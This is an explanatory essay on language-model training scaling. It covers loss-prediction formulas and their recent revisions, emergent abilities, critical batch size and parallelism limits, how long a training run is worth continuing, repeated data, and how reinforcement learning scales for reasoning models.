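Another million steps would double the compute and lower the loss by 0.008. The typical probability of the right token (the geometric mean) would rise from 14.6 to 14.7 percent. An unlimited supply of new text would lower the loss by only 0.037. Apart from the floor on the loss, model size is the main limit. Doubling the parameters would take the same extra compute as another million steps and lower the loss by almost twice as much.

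The run has 100 tokens per parameter, five times the Chinchilla ratio. According to the formula, the best use of the same compute would be a model of about 240 billion parameters trained on 4.2 trillion tokens, but its loss would be only 0.005 lower. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the ratio of 20 is best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. Developers often accept a slightly higher loss because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

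The formula of Kaplan and colleagues also predicts little gain from more steps. After a million steps, its step term is between 0.01 and 0.02, depending on the adjustment for batch size. The formula has no floor, so in it the other 1.65 comes from the size of the model. Kaplan and colleagues knew that their trends had to level off somewhere, and guessed that the floor might be around 1.7, where two of their formulas began to contradict each other.

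A 0.008 reduction in loss may matter a good deal. It is only 0.4 percent of the total loss but 7.5 percent of the loss that can still be removed, and Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the distance from the minimum could be the more meaningful measure. The refitted formula predicts a loss only 0.026 lower for Chinchilla (1.974) than for Gopher (2.000), yet Chinchilla scored more than 7 percentage points higher on MMLU.

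### What recent work has revised

The advice to increase parameters and tokens together has held up fairly well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) varied the original analysis in several ways and confirmed the result. Most doubts are about the formula's shape and how far it can be extrapolated.

The formula adds the model-size and data terms, which implies that extra text lowers the loss equally for small and large models. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this at Meta on two sets of training runs, one of 404 and one of 134. They found that increasing model size and data together lowered the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects. The additive formula was accurate when size and data were in balance but wrong by several percent when they were far out of balance. Their fix raises the sum of the two terms to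 a power, k, and then adds the floor. With k = 1 it is the Chinchilla formula, but values between 0.31 and 0.45 fit their data better. For the largest of the test models in the 134-run set, the average error fell from 5.2 to 0.7 percent. In the illustrative run, an error of 5 percent on a loss of 1.93 is about twelve times the gain from doubling the tokens.

The new formula also lowered the estimated floor on loss, from 1.75 to 1.14 on the smaller set and from 0.45 to almost zero on the larger one. Videau and colleagues don't conclude that text has no entropy. None of the runs came close to the point where loss stops falling, so we can't tell from the data how much of the remaining loss is permanent. On the original Chinchilla data, k was much closer to 1 and the new formula did about as well as the old one. The floor of 1.82 is therefore a reasonable estimate for that data, though nobody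 has observed it directly.

Even when the curve's shape is fixed, its constants are uncertain. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) applied the usual fitting method to four published sets of training runs, then looked for other constants that matched the same runs at least as well. When they extended all the curves to 300 times the largest run's compute, the estimates of how much compute a given loss would require differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Better fitting would narrow these differences, since the usual method missed the best possible fit by 2 to 180 percent, but it would not always eliminate them. In an artificial example, two fits within 1 percent of the best still gave estimates that differed by a factor of 75.

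The illustrative run is well outside the range of the original experiments, which stopped at about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. Its loss of 1.926 is therefore an extrapolation, and the third decimal place is only useful for showing how the formula works. The gain from doubling the tokens is also uncertain. With the original constants of Hoffmann and colleagues, it would be 0.015 instead of 0.008, which is still small.

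The formulas for predicting loss describe what well-tuned training iterations can achieve. A badly tuned run may use the same compute and achieve much less, so loss does not fall predictably in every series of runs. Lourie and colleagues trained models with between 4 million and 268 million parameters, trying many combinations of learning rate and other settings. When they picked the best of 4 or 16 combinations at each size, they saw no usable scaling law. It became visible with 64 combinations and accurate with 256. Small models were harder to tune. About 8 percent of the combinations came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28 percent at 134 million.

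### From better prediction to better performance

Lower loss should improve performance because a language model answers a question by producing tokens, and the probability that it gives a particular answer is e^(−loss), where the loss is the total over the tokens of that answer. But pretraining loss is an average over all kinds of text, and a lower average doesn't necessarily mean a lower loss on the answers to exam questions.

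In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues tested the connection between loss and capability by training more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same data with the same tokenization and network design. On 12 English and Chinese benchmarks, models with the same loss had about the same score, whether they reached that loss through size or longer training. Among these models, at least, a small one trained for a long time did as well as a larger one trained for less.

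*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) also supports this conclusion. It tested models of several sizes, trained with various methods of getting more out of a limited dataset, and found that they all fell on one curve of task performance against loss. For the hardest tasks, performance was measured as the probability the models gave to the correct answer, because their actual answers were almost never right.

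The relation between loss and task scores is much less regular across different experiments. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed published data and found that scores closely followed a simple trend in only 39 percent of cases. Small changes in the set-up could change the trend completely, so researchers can't safely assume that a relation found in one family of models holds in another.

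### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Some scores barely change for a long time and then rise. In 2022, Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. If such abilities are common, a developer cannot predict them from smaller models, even when the loss follows its formula closely.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jump may come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a problem has a 20-token answer and the model gets credit only if every token is right:

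| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token | Chance that all 20 are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 82% |

As training continues, the model assigns a steadily higher probability to each correct token, but the score for the whole answer stays near zero and then rises sharply. A researcher who scored the tokens separately would have seen the improvement before that rise.

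This is convincing for tasks with long answers and all-or-nothing scoring, but it is harder to apply to multiple-choice exams, where the answer is a single letter. Du and colleagues found that their models stayed at chance on MMLU, a similar Chinese exam and two sets of arithmetic word problems until the loss fell to about 2.2. For the two exams, they also measured the probability that the models gave to the correct option. This probability can rise gradually, but it also stayed flat until about the same loss. The format can't be the whole explanation either, because scores on a reading test with a similar format improved from the start.

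One of their measures, the Brier score, was already improving while accuracy was at chance. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. Du and colleagues argue that a better Brier score does not always indicate progress on the task. They have a point, since a model that guesses at random can improve its score just by becoming less confident. Still, the improvement shows that something was changing below the threshold, and a different measure might have detected the beginnings of the ability.

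Researchers also disagree about what the ability is. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses a 2024 study by Lu and colleagues, who attribute supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt. Even if they are right, a developer would still need to know when the combination starts to work.

The evidence favours a position between the two. Many jumps result from how the models are scored, and even at the thresholds that Du and colleagues found, scores begin to climb gradually. That is still enough to make a forecast fail, because someone who had only seen models with a loss above 2.2 would have had no sign of progress on MMLU, even from the probability the models gave to the correct answer. The 2.2 threshold applies to Du and colleagues' mixture of English and Chinese text, so it can't be used to judge the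 illustrative run, whose loss refers to different data.

### Equal loss, unequal skill

Loss is an average over tokens, so very different improvements can lower it by the same amount. The gain of 0.008 from another million steps could mean that every token became 0.8 percent more probable, or that one token in a hundred, perhaps the ones in mathematical arguments, became 2.2 times as probable while the rest stayed the same. The second model would be much better at mathematics, but both would have the same loss.

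Lower loss also does not always mean better performance when models differ in their network or training settings. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares a wide network of 64 layers with a narrower one of 256, both trained on the same 250 billion tokens. The wide network had a clearly lower training loss but did slightly worse on the benchmarks. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), the models differed only in weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small during training. After further training on reasoning tasks, some models with similar pretraining losses performed differently, and the model with the lowest loss did not always perform best.

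Some of these mismatches may be noise. The eight small models in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) had 150 million parameters each. All seven models with a modified training method beat the standard one, but the one with the lowest loss came second in accuracy. A difference of 0.05 in loss went with only one or two percentage points of average accuracy. At that rate, an improvement of 0.008 in loss would not show up in benchmark scores, though the comparison of Gopher and Chinchilla suggests that it might have a larger effect in large models.

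Loss tracks large improvements within one family of models well, but it is a poor measure of small differences or of any single skill. It also reflects little of the gain from later training by reward, which can make a model better at mathematics or programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

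## Why more compute does not always buy useful iterations

In the illustrative run, 20,000 chips complete a million training iterations in about nine days. With 80,000 chips, a developer might hope to finish in a quarter of the time, or to complete four million iterations in the same nine days. How close the developer gets depends on whether the extra chips make each iteration faster or only let it process more data.

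### Serial steps, parallel work

Training iterations have to run one after another, but many chips can share the work within each one. In data parallelism, each group of chips processes its own part of the batch, and the groups then average their gradients. Chips can also split the model, so each holds a slice of every layer (tensor parallelism) or a few complete layers (pipeline parallelism).

If a developer splits a training step over too many chips, the matrices (tables of numbers) that each chip multiplies become too small, and the chips spend their time waiting for data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculate that an H100 working with 8-bit numbers can do about 300 multiplications and additions in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. To avoid waiting, it has to use each number it reads many times, which requires matrices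 with at least about 900 rows and columns.

Pipeline parallelism also leaves chips idle at the start and end of each step, while the first or last piece of the batch passes through the layers. With ten groups of chips in line and the batch cut into 30 pieces, a simple schedule wastes 23 percent of the time. Cutting the batch into more pieces reduces this waste but makes each piece smaller. A bigger batch can be cut into more pieces without shrinking them, so it is the easiest way to keep more chips busy.

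### What a bigger batch buys

The gradient from one batch is an estimate of the true gradient, which is the average over all the text the model could train on. As in an opinion poll, a larger sample gives a more accurate estimate. When the batch is small, the estimate is mostly noise, so doubling the batch lets the developer raise the learning rate and make almost twice as much progress per step. Once the batch is large enough that the estimate is nearly exact, doubling it again uses twice the compute per step for almost no benefit.

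McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this into a formula:

improvement per step = largest possible improvement / (1 + B_noise / B)

B is the batch size. B_noise, the noise scale, is roughly the variance of the gradient across examples divided by the gradient's squared length. When B equals B_noise, a step makes half the progress it would with a noise-free gradient.

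If the noise scale stays the same throughout the run, the number of steps needed to reach a given loss is S = S_min × (1 + B_noise / B), where S_min is the number needed with perfect gradients. The number of examples processed is E = B × S, which comes to E_min × (1 + B / B_noise), where E_min is the number needed with very small batches. It follows that

(S / S_min − 1) × (E / E_min − 1) = 1

The critical batch size is the minimum number of examples (E_min) divided by the minimum number of steps (S_min). A run at this batch size needs twice as many examples and twice as many steps as those minimums. The noise scale changes during training, so McCandlish and colleagues fitted the formula to complete training runs.

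Suppose the critical batch size for the illustrative run is 10 million tokens, the batch size it already uses. Then S_min is 500,000 steps and E_min is 5 trillion tokens. The table shows other ways to reach the same loss. The number of chips scales in proportion to the batch size, so every step still takes three quarters of a second.

| Batch (tokens) | Steps | Tokens processed | Chips | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
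| 2.5 million | 2,500,000 | 6.25 trillion | 5,000 | 21.7 |
| 10 million | 1,000,000 | 10 trillion | 20,000 | 8.7 |
| 40 million | 625,000 | 25 trillion | 80,000 | 5.4 |
| 160 million | 531,250 | 85 trillion | 320,000 | 4.6 |

A batch four times larger cuts the steps from 1,000,000 to 625,000 and finishes the run about three days sooner, but it takes 2.5 times as many tokens and therefore 2.5 times the compute. For the same reason, the developer couldn't finish the run in three hours by using all of Colossus 2. With a batch 75 times larger, to match the site's computing power, the run would still take 4.4 days and use 38 times the compute.

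### How large the critical batch size is

McCandlish and colleagues tested their formula on eight tasks, tuning the learning rate separately for each batch size. The critical batch size ranged from 20 images for a small image model to at least 10 million observations for agents playing the video game Dota 2. It usually grew tenfold or more during a single run, because the gradient shrinks as the loss falls while the noise stays about the same. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph explain this intuitively by saying that the better a model predicts, the more text it takes to detect its remaining errors.

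Larger models reach lower losses and train on more text, so it is hard to tell which of these raises the critical batch size. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (Zhang, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) separated the effects of model size and training text, using models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. With the text fixed at 3 billion tokens, the fitted trend implied that a model ten times larger had a critical batch size only 1.2 times larger. When the text also grew tenfold, the critical batch size roughly tripled. Increasing the text alone had a similar effect. Model size therefore seems to matter mainly because developers train larger models on more text.

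Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured how this limit, the critical batch size, changes during a run. They took saved copies of two language models from the Allen Institute for AI, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and continued training each copy on 2 billion tokens with various batch sizes. They defined the critical batch size as the largest one that kept the loss within 0.01 of the loss with smaller batches. It was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at around 17 million tokens for both models. The noise scale, which should have predicted it, underestimated it by several orders of magnitude. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) points out that the measurement assumes the learning rate should rise with the square root of the batch size.

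Merrill and colleagues then trained a model with 1 billion parameters, doubling the batch size twice as the critical batch size rose. It reached a slightly lower loss than the original model with 43 percent fewer steps. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) trained a small model on 10.4 billion tokens at batch sizes ranging from 256,000 to 2 million tokens. The final losses were within about 0.004 of each other, although the largest batch took about 5,000 steps and the smallest about 40,000. Below the critical batch size, the result depends on the total amount of text processed, and the number of steps has almost no effect.

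It is unclear how the limit behaves in much longer runs. Zhang's results suggest that it grows with roughly the square root of the amount of text, but if it levels off at 17 million tokens, the average over a run cannot keep growing. Merrill and colleagues leave the question open. The answer matters for large runs. A developer who followed the advice of Hoffmann and colleagues would use about 32 times as many tokens with 1,000 times the compute. That run would need about six times as many steps if the limit keeps growing, and 32 times as many if it has levelled off.

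### Where the 2018 formula fails

With AdamW, the method most developers use to turn gradients into updates, smaller batches do not always need fewer tokens. The formula implies that they do, and so that a developer with unlimited time should train on one example at a time. In *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, Schaipp (2026) fitted a loss formula with separate terms for batch size and number of steps to 246 published results, each using the best learning rate for its settings. In the fitted formula, the best batch size grows as the amount of text to the power 0.566.

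Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, also found that one batch size needed the least text to reach a given loss, and that this best size was larger for lower losses. They trained models of up to 1 billion parameters with a constant learning rate, as many developers now do for most of a run, and concluded that the idea of a critical batch size no longer holds in such runs. This may be too strong, because they used the same learning rate for every batch size, and part of the effect could come from a rate that was too high for small batches.

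For the 10 trillion tokens of the illustrative run, Schaipp's formula gives a best batch size of about 15 million tokens. Batch sizes within a roughly fourfold range waste at most 5 percent of the compute. If the best batch size is in the middle of that range, the developer could divide the text into anything from 330,000 to 1.3 million steps with about the same result. Other published formulas that Schaipp lists give between 12 and 76 million tokens (assuming passages of 4,096 tokens for the lowest), so the best batch size is very uncertain.

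The critical batch size of 10 million tokens in the example may therefore be too low. Zhang and colleagues define it as the batch size at which a run needs 20 percent more steps than perfect scaling would require, whereas McCandlish and colleagues allow 100 percent more. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports Zhang's trend as critical batch size growing with the 0.47 power of the amount of text. Extending that trend to 10 trillion tokens gives a critical batch size of about 23 million tokens by Zhang's definition and 115 million by McCandlish's. Quadrupling the batch in the example would then require only 24 percent more tokens and would cut the steps to about 310,000. But this assumes that the trend continues to about 400 times as much text as the largest experiments used, and Merrill's plateau suggests that it may not.

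### Delays within a step

A developer can also use extra chips to make each step faster without changing the batch. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's calculation, utilisation starts to fall when the chips can no longer exchange results as fast as they produce them. By their formula, this happens at roughly 50,000 chips for the illustrative run, assuming 100 layers and the H100 systems they describe. At full utilisation, that many chips would finish the run in under four days with no extra tokens. Adding more chips would still shorten the run, but each would save less time.

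Each training step also has a minimum duration that adding chips cannot reduce. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that each matrix multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds, including the time to start it and pass on the result. In their simplified model, every layer needs two multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, so a step through 100 layers takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, and a million steps take at least an hour. Steps in the illustrative run are about 200 times longer than this minimum, so these delays hardly matter there.

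These limits matter more for much larger runs, which need more steps in the same time. For a three-month run, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that utilisation starts to fall above about 10^28 FLOP, and that runs above about 10^31 FLOP are impossible with hardware like that of 2024. The lower figure is about 20 times the compute used to train Grok 4. Both estimates are theoretical and could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, partly because they grow with the square of the batch size in the simplified formulas. Using a batch of 17 million tokens, instead of the 4 million the researchers usually assume, would raise both estimates about 18-fold. Better networks would help too, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that hardware alone could raise the limits more than a hundredfold.

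### How long a run is worth continuing

A developer can always get more steps by training for longer, but a very long run ends up using outdated chips and methods. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) considers a developer who must finish by a fixed date and wants the most compute for its money. Starting later leaves the developer less time to train but lets it buy better chips.

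If performance per dollar grows at a continuous rate of g per year, a short delay of d years makes the run faster by a fraction g × d and shorter by a fraction d / L, where L is its length. The two effects cancel when L = 1 / g. If a run is longer than that, the developer would have done better to start later. Better methods and growing budgets are further reasons to wait:

| What improves with waiting | Growth rate per year | Longest worthwhile run |
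|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Chips and methods | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Chips, methods and budgets | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

With chips and methods improving at these rates, a run that starts 1.2 years before the deadline does the equivalent of about 75 percent more calculation than one that starts three years before it. The last two rows assume that the developer cannot add chips during a run. A developer that can add them no longer has to wait for a bigger budget, but it must keep using the methods it started with. Sevilla and colleagues added this case in May 2026, which gives a limit of 10.2 months.

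Epoch AI has since updated the calculation with faster progress in methods (a factor of 3 a year) and chips (a factor of 1.35 a year). Epoch AI leaves out growing budgets because it believes that developers can add new chips partway through a run. The longest worthwhile run is then 8.6 months (interval 6.1 to 14.2 months). Training time for the leading language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. At that rate, it would reach the limit around May 2027 (interval August 2025 to September 2029).

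Developers may not think this way. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* argues that two of the model's assumptions are false and that the data do not support its account of how researchers behave. The lengths of past runs fit all but the shortest of the proposed limits, but this is only weak support, because runs could be short for many other reasons, such as hardware failures or pressure to release a model. In an undated reply under the post, Epoch staff defended the calculation as an upper limit and said that recent large runs often took up to 90 days. They estimated that run length was growing by about 30 percent a year, which would lead to nine-month runs only at the end of the decade.

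We don't know whether training runs have already stopped getting longer. May 2027 is a projection, and there is so little data on recent closed models that a change could easily go unnoticed. When run length levels off, training compute can keep growing at its past rate only if developers add chips faster. They would then have to use those chips to make each step bigger or faster, where the limits on batch size and communication apply again.

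### When the text runs out

The formulas for predicting loss assume that every step uses new text. If a developer runs out of suitable text, further training iterations have to repeat it. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports that a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on the same text for up to about four passes was nearly as good as training on new text. The gains remained meaningful up to about 16 passes and ended at around 40.

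*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes their formula, in which the value of each repetition declines exponentially. For U distinct tokens and R repetitions after the first pass,

equivalent new tokens = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R / R*))]

The constant R* sets how quickly repetition loses value. The total cannot exceed U × (1 + R*), however long training continues. The table applies the formula to the illustrative run with R* = 15, which roughly fits the findings. Every row has a million steps, 10 trillion processed tokens and the same compute.

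| Distinct tokens | Passes | Equivalent new tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 1 | 10 trillion |
| 2.5 trillion | 4 | 9.3 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 10 | 7.8 trillion |
| 625 billion | 16 | 6.6 trillion |
| 250 billion | 40 | 3.7 trillion |

If the developer has only 250 billion distinct tokens, nearly two thirds of the processed tokens add nothing, although the developer pays to process all of them. Even so, the formula overestimates the value of heavy repetition, because it implies that another pass can never do harm.

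*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) tested what happens when a developer has plenty of compute but little text. The models had 300 million parameters and were trained on 200 million tokens, about a thirtieth of what the Chinchilla ratio would suggest. Repeating the text lowered the loss on new text at first, but after too many passes the models overfit, learning details of the training text that did not help them predict new text, and the loss rose. Muennighoff and colleagues knew about this effect but left out most of the overfitting runs when they fitted their formula.

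A larger model doesn't solve the problem by itself, because with a fixed amount of text the loss also starts to rise once the model is too big. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) lists changing the regularisation, the settings that discourage a model from fitting its training text too closely, as another way to use spare compute. Text shortages often affect only one part of the training mix, such as a language with few written sources, and good text in another language can partly make up for them.

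Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, proposes a loss formula that counts distinct and repeated examples separately and allows for overfitting. Its predicted loss never exceeds that of a model that has learned nothing, whereas the Chinchilla formula's grows without limit as the amount of text shrinks to zero. Bryant tested the formula on four kinds of network and on five published sets of language-model runs. It predicted the larger runs in those five sets at least as accurately as the best earlier formulas. The formula also accounts for the price of data. As text becomes more expensive, the best plan shifts towards less text and more passes over it.

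### Which limit comes first

Compute limits the illustrative run as long as the developer has 10 trillion tokens of suitable text. The run takes nine days, far less than any estimate of the longest worthwhile run, so a developer with more compute could train for more steps or, better, train a larger model.

Serial time becomes the limit when the developer wants to finish training quickly. Training the same model in one day would require far more chips than the developer could use efficiently. A larger batch cannot reduce the run below S_min, which is 500,000 steps in the example and takes more than four days at the present speed. The rest of the saving would have to come from faster steps, but the network limits how fast each step can run.

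If the developer were willing to train for longer, it would probably run out of text before it ran out of time. At three quarters of a second per step, 8.6 months allows 30 million steps. With batches of 10 million tokens, the run would process 300 trillion tokens and use 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, less than half the compute of Grok 4. Even if it made four passes over its data, the developer would need 75 trillion distinct tokens.

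*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* combines compute and data limits in one formula and adds a case in which the model's size is the limit. In that case, neither more text nor more passes would help much, and the developer should use its compute for a larger model. In very large runs, serial time could become a problem even without a tight deadline, especially if the critical batch size has stopped growing. If it had, a run with 1,000 times the compute of the illustrative one would need 32 million steps, slightly more than fit into 8.6 months at the present speed, and each step would require 32 times as much calculation.

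## Iterations of trial and error

A developer that runs short of training text can still train a model by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model learns from its own scored attempts at a task. Most public RL studies use mathematics and programming problems whose solutions can be checked automatically.

### One update by hand

Suppose a model can try to solve an equation by algebra, systematic search or guessing, and picks among them at random with fixed probabilities. In four attempts, algebra and search each give the right answer once, and guessing gives a wrong answer twice.

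*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) describes the standard method, in which a right answer earns a reward of +1 and a wrong one −1. To calculate each attempt's advantage, the training program subtracts the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. For a group of two right and two wrong answers, the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1.

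As in the earlier example with "mat" and "sofa", each method has a score that softmax turns into a probability. For each method, the program adds up the advantages of the attempts that used it, divides by four (the number of attempts), multiplies by the learning rate of 0.5 and adds the result to the method's score.

| Method | Probability before | Attempts | Total advantage | Change in score | Probability after |
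|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.250 | 1 | +1 | +0.125 | 0.296 |
| Search | 0.250 | 1 | +1 | +0.125 | 0.296 |
| Guessing | 0.500 | 2 | −2 | −0.250 | 0.407 |

If algebra and search always work and guessing never does, the model's chance of a right answer rises from 50 to 59 percent without anyone showing it a correct solution. A fourth method that the model never tried would have earned no credit, however good it was.

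A real model's attempt is a string of thousands of tokens, not a choice from a list of methods. Training assigns every token the advantage calculated for the whole attempt. If a correct solution includes unnecessary steps, the update makes those steps more likely too, and it takes many attempts for such effects to average out.

A success gets a larger advantage when it is rare. If one attempt in four is right, that attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has −0.58. But if all the attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. When a model solves a problem 1 percent of the time, 16 attempts will all fail in 85 percent of cases. Khatri and colleagues left problems out of the update when all the attempts had the same result, and permanently dropped any problem that the model solved at least 90 percent of the time. Both changes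 improved performance in the long run.

### One reward for thousands of tokens

In pretraining, the model gets a correction for its prediction of every token. In most of the reinforcement learning (RL) runs by Khatri and colleagues, a training step used 48 problems with 16 attempts each, and an attempt could be about 14,000 tokens long. A step could therefore use up to 11 million tokens, slightly more than a batch in the illustrative pretraining run, but it produced only 768 rewards, one per attempt. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), estimates that RL gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining does. Developers can also reward intermediate steps in the reasoning. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) describes rewards for final answers as needing little compute but weak, and points out that using another model to judge the reasoning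 adds compute.

Most of the hardware in RL generates attempts. Khatri and colleagues used 64 of 80 chips for this and only 16 for updating the parameters. But generation accounts for only a quarter of the FLOP if the program uses every attempt once, because a token takes about 2N FLOP to generate and 6N to learn from, where N is the number of parameters. Generation is slow because the chips produce each attempt one token at a time and spend much of that time reading parameters from memory. RL therefore takes up a larger share of training when measured in chip-hours than in FLOP.

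It also makes the steps slow. The first thousand steps in most of these runs took about 1,500 chip-hours, so a step on 80 chips lasted just over a minute, even though the model had only 8 billion parameters. A step in the illustrative pretraining run takes three quarters of a second, but on far more chips. To save time, the generating chips can keep working while the others update the model, so that some attempts come from a version that is a few updates old. Khatri and colleagues allowed a lag of up to eight updates, which reduced idle time and reached about the same final performance as a more conventional arrangement.

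The training program has to correct for the lag between the version of the model that generated the text and the current one. It weights each token by its probability under the current version divided by its probability under the older one, up to a limit. Small rounding differences between the software that generates text and the software that trains the model can distort this ratio. In one series of runs, reducing these differences by calculating the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers raised the projected final pass rate from 52 to 61 percent.

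### Learning from its own attempts

Since the model produces its own training data, RL might only make it more reliable at things it could already do. One test is to compare how many problems a model solves on the first try with how many it solves at least once in 1,024 tries. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to two open models trained on 48,000 mathematics problems. After RL, the models usually solved more problems on the first try but fewer within 1,024 tries, especially in mathematics.

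There were exceptions. On a puzzle that one of the models rarely solved at first, RL raised its success rate on the first try from 3.8 to 9.9 percent, and within 1,024 tries from 34 to 51 percent. Cheng and colleagues also sorted that model's solutions by approach. The average number of different approaches per question fell from 3.24 before RL to 2.66 after, but about 13 percent of the solutions after RL took an approach that appeared in none of the original model's 16 solutions to the same question.

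An approach missing from 16 samples may just be rare, so its absence doesn't prove that RL invented it. In Cheng and colleagues' mathematical model, RL only shifts probability among approaches that the AI model already has. That is enough to produce both results, because the number of problems solved within 1,024 tries depends mostly on approaches that are almost never used, which RL can make more or less common.

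What RL can bring out of a model depends heavily on its pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) studied this with chess, training models first on human play and then by RL. Longer pretraining consistently improved the chance of succeeding at least once in many tries.

### The curves that laboratories publish

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, gave the first detailed public account of training a reasoning model mainly by RL when it released R1 in early 2025. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* notes that R1's reasoning improved strongly with more compute in the RL phase, and cites an estimate that this phase cost only about $1 million.

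OpenAI had already published a chart for o1, its first reasoning model. The model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose roughly log-linearly with compute, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute added about the same number of percentage points. By Ord's reading, a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised o1's score from about 33 to 66 percent. In a later chart for o3, the score rose from about 26 to 88 percent as compute increased 10,000-fold.

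Other laboratories report the same pattern. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic sees log-linear gains with training time on many kinds of RL tasks. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows log-linear growth in performance on the training problems as the number of RL steps increases, and steady gains on problems the model had not trained on. Meta's chart plots performance against training iterations, but it doesn't separate the effect of iterations from that of compute, since every additional step also uses more compute.

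Companies choose which curves to publish, and OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis of its o1 chart. The study by Khatri and colleagues is more informative because it used more than 400,000 chip-hours to compare methods openly. They fitted this formula to the pass rate R on problems held out from training:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the RL compute, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In the longest run, a fit to the first 50,000 chip-hours gave a ceiling of 64.5 percent, and the next 50,000 followed the predicted curve closely. A power law fitted to the same data predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem.

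The ceiling is specific to the model, the set of problems and the training method. Longer attempts and larger batches slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A larger model surpassed the smaller one's performance using a sixth as much RL compute. These runs also repeatedly used the same roughly 53,000 problems, so part of the ceiling may come from a shortage of problems.

### A straight line below a ceiling

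A log-linear curve would pass 100 percent if it went on for long enough, so it has to bend somewhere. The formula of Khatri and colleagues is nearly straight in the middle. With B = 1, successive doublings of compute give these gains:

| Compute, relative to C_mid | Share of the possible gain | Added by the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 20% | |
| 1/2 | 33% | 13 points |
| 1 | 50% | 17 points |
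| 2 | 67% | 17 points |
| 4 | 80% | 13 points |
| 8 | 89% | 9 points |
| 16 | 94% | 5 points |

Someone who had measured only the first five rows could easily fit a straight line to them and expect the next two doublings to take the model past its ceiling.

Cheng and colleagues tried both kinds of curve on two of their own training runs. Over the first 200 steps, the curves were almost indistinguishable. They then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, but the one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off, so the straight line overestimated its performance. Forecasts were also less reliable for programming and planning tests than for mathematics, the main subject of training. Khatri and colleagues had tested their curves only on the kinds of problems used in training, so the accuracy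 of their forecasts may not carry over to other kinds.

Cheng and colleagues derived both curves from their model of how RL shifts probability among approaches, and found that each is a good approximation over a limited range. The derivation explains why such curves are common, but it assumes a single training problem, so it can't predict the ceiling for a commercial model. Beyond language models, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size, batch size and learning rate for RL follow power laws in compute. RL is becoming more predictable, but no public formula covers the scale at which the largest developers work.

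### Longer answers

RL also changes how much a model writes. If attempts that work through a problem and check the result are right more often, RL makes such attempts more likely, and the model learns to produce a long chain of reasoning before its answer. Each token in the chain takes about 2N FLOP of inference compute, where N is the number of parameters. For the illustrative model of 100 billion parameters, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP and one of 30,000 tokens takes 6 × 10^15. A billion of the longer answers would use as much compute as the pretraining run.

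It is hard to separate what RL contributes from what longer chains of reasoning contribute. In an example that Ord analyses, the reasoning model did somewhat better than its base model with the same number of tokens, but most of its gain came from using chains about 30 times as long. The two contributions can't simply be added, because without RL the base model would have got much less out of the extra tokens.

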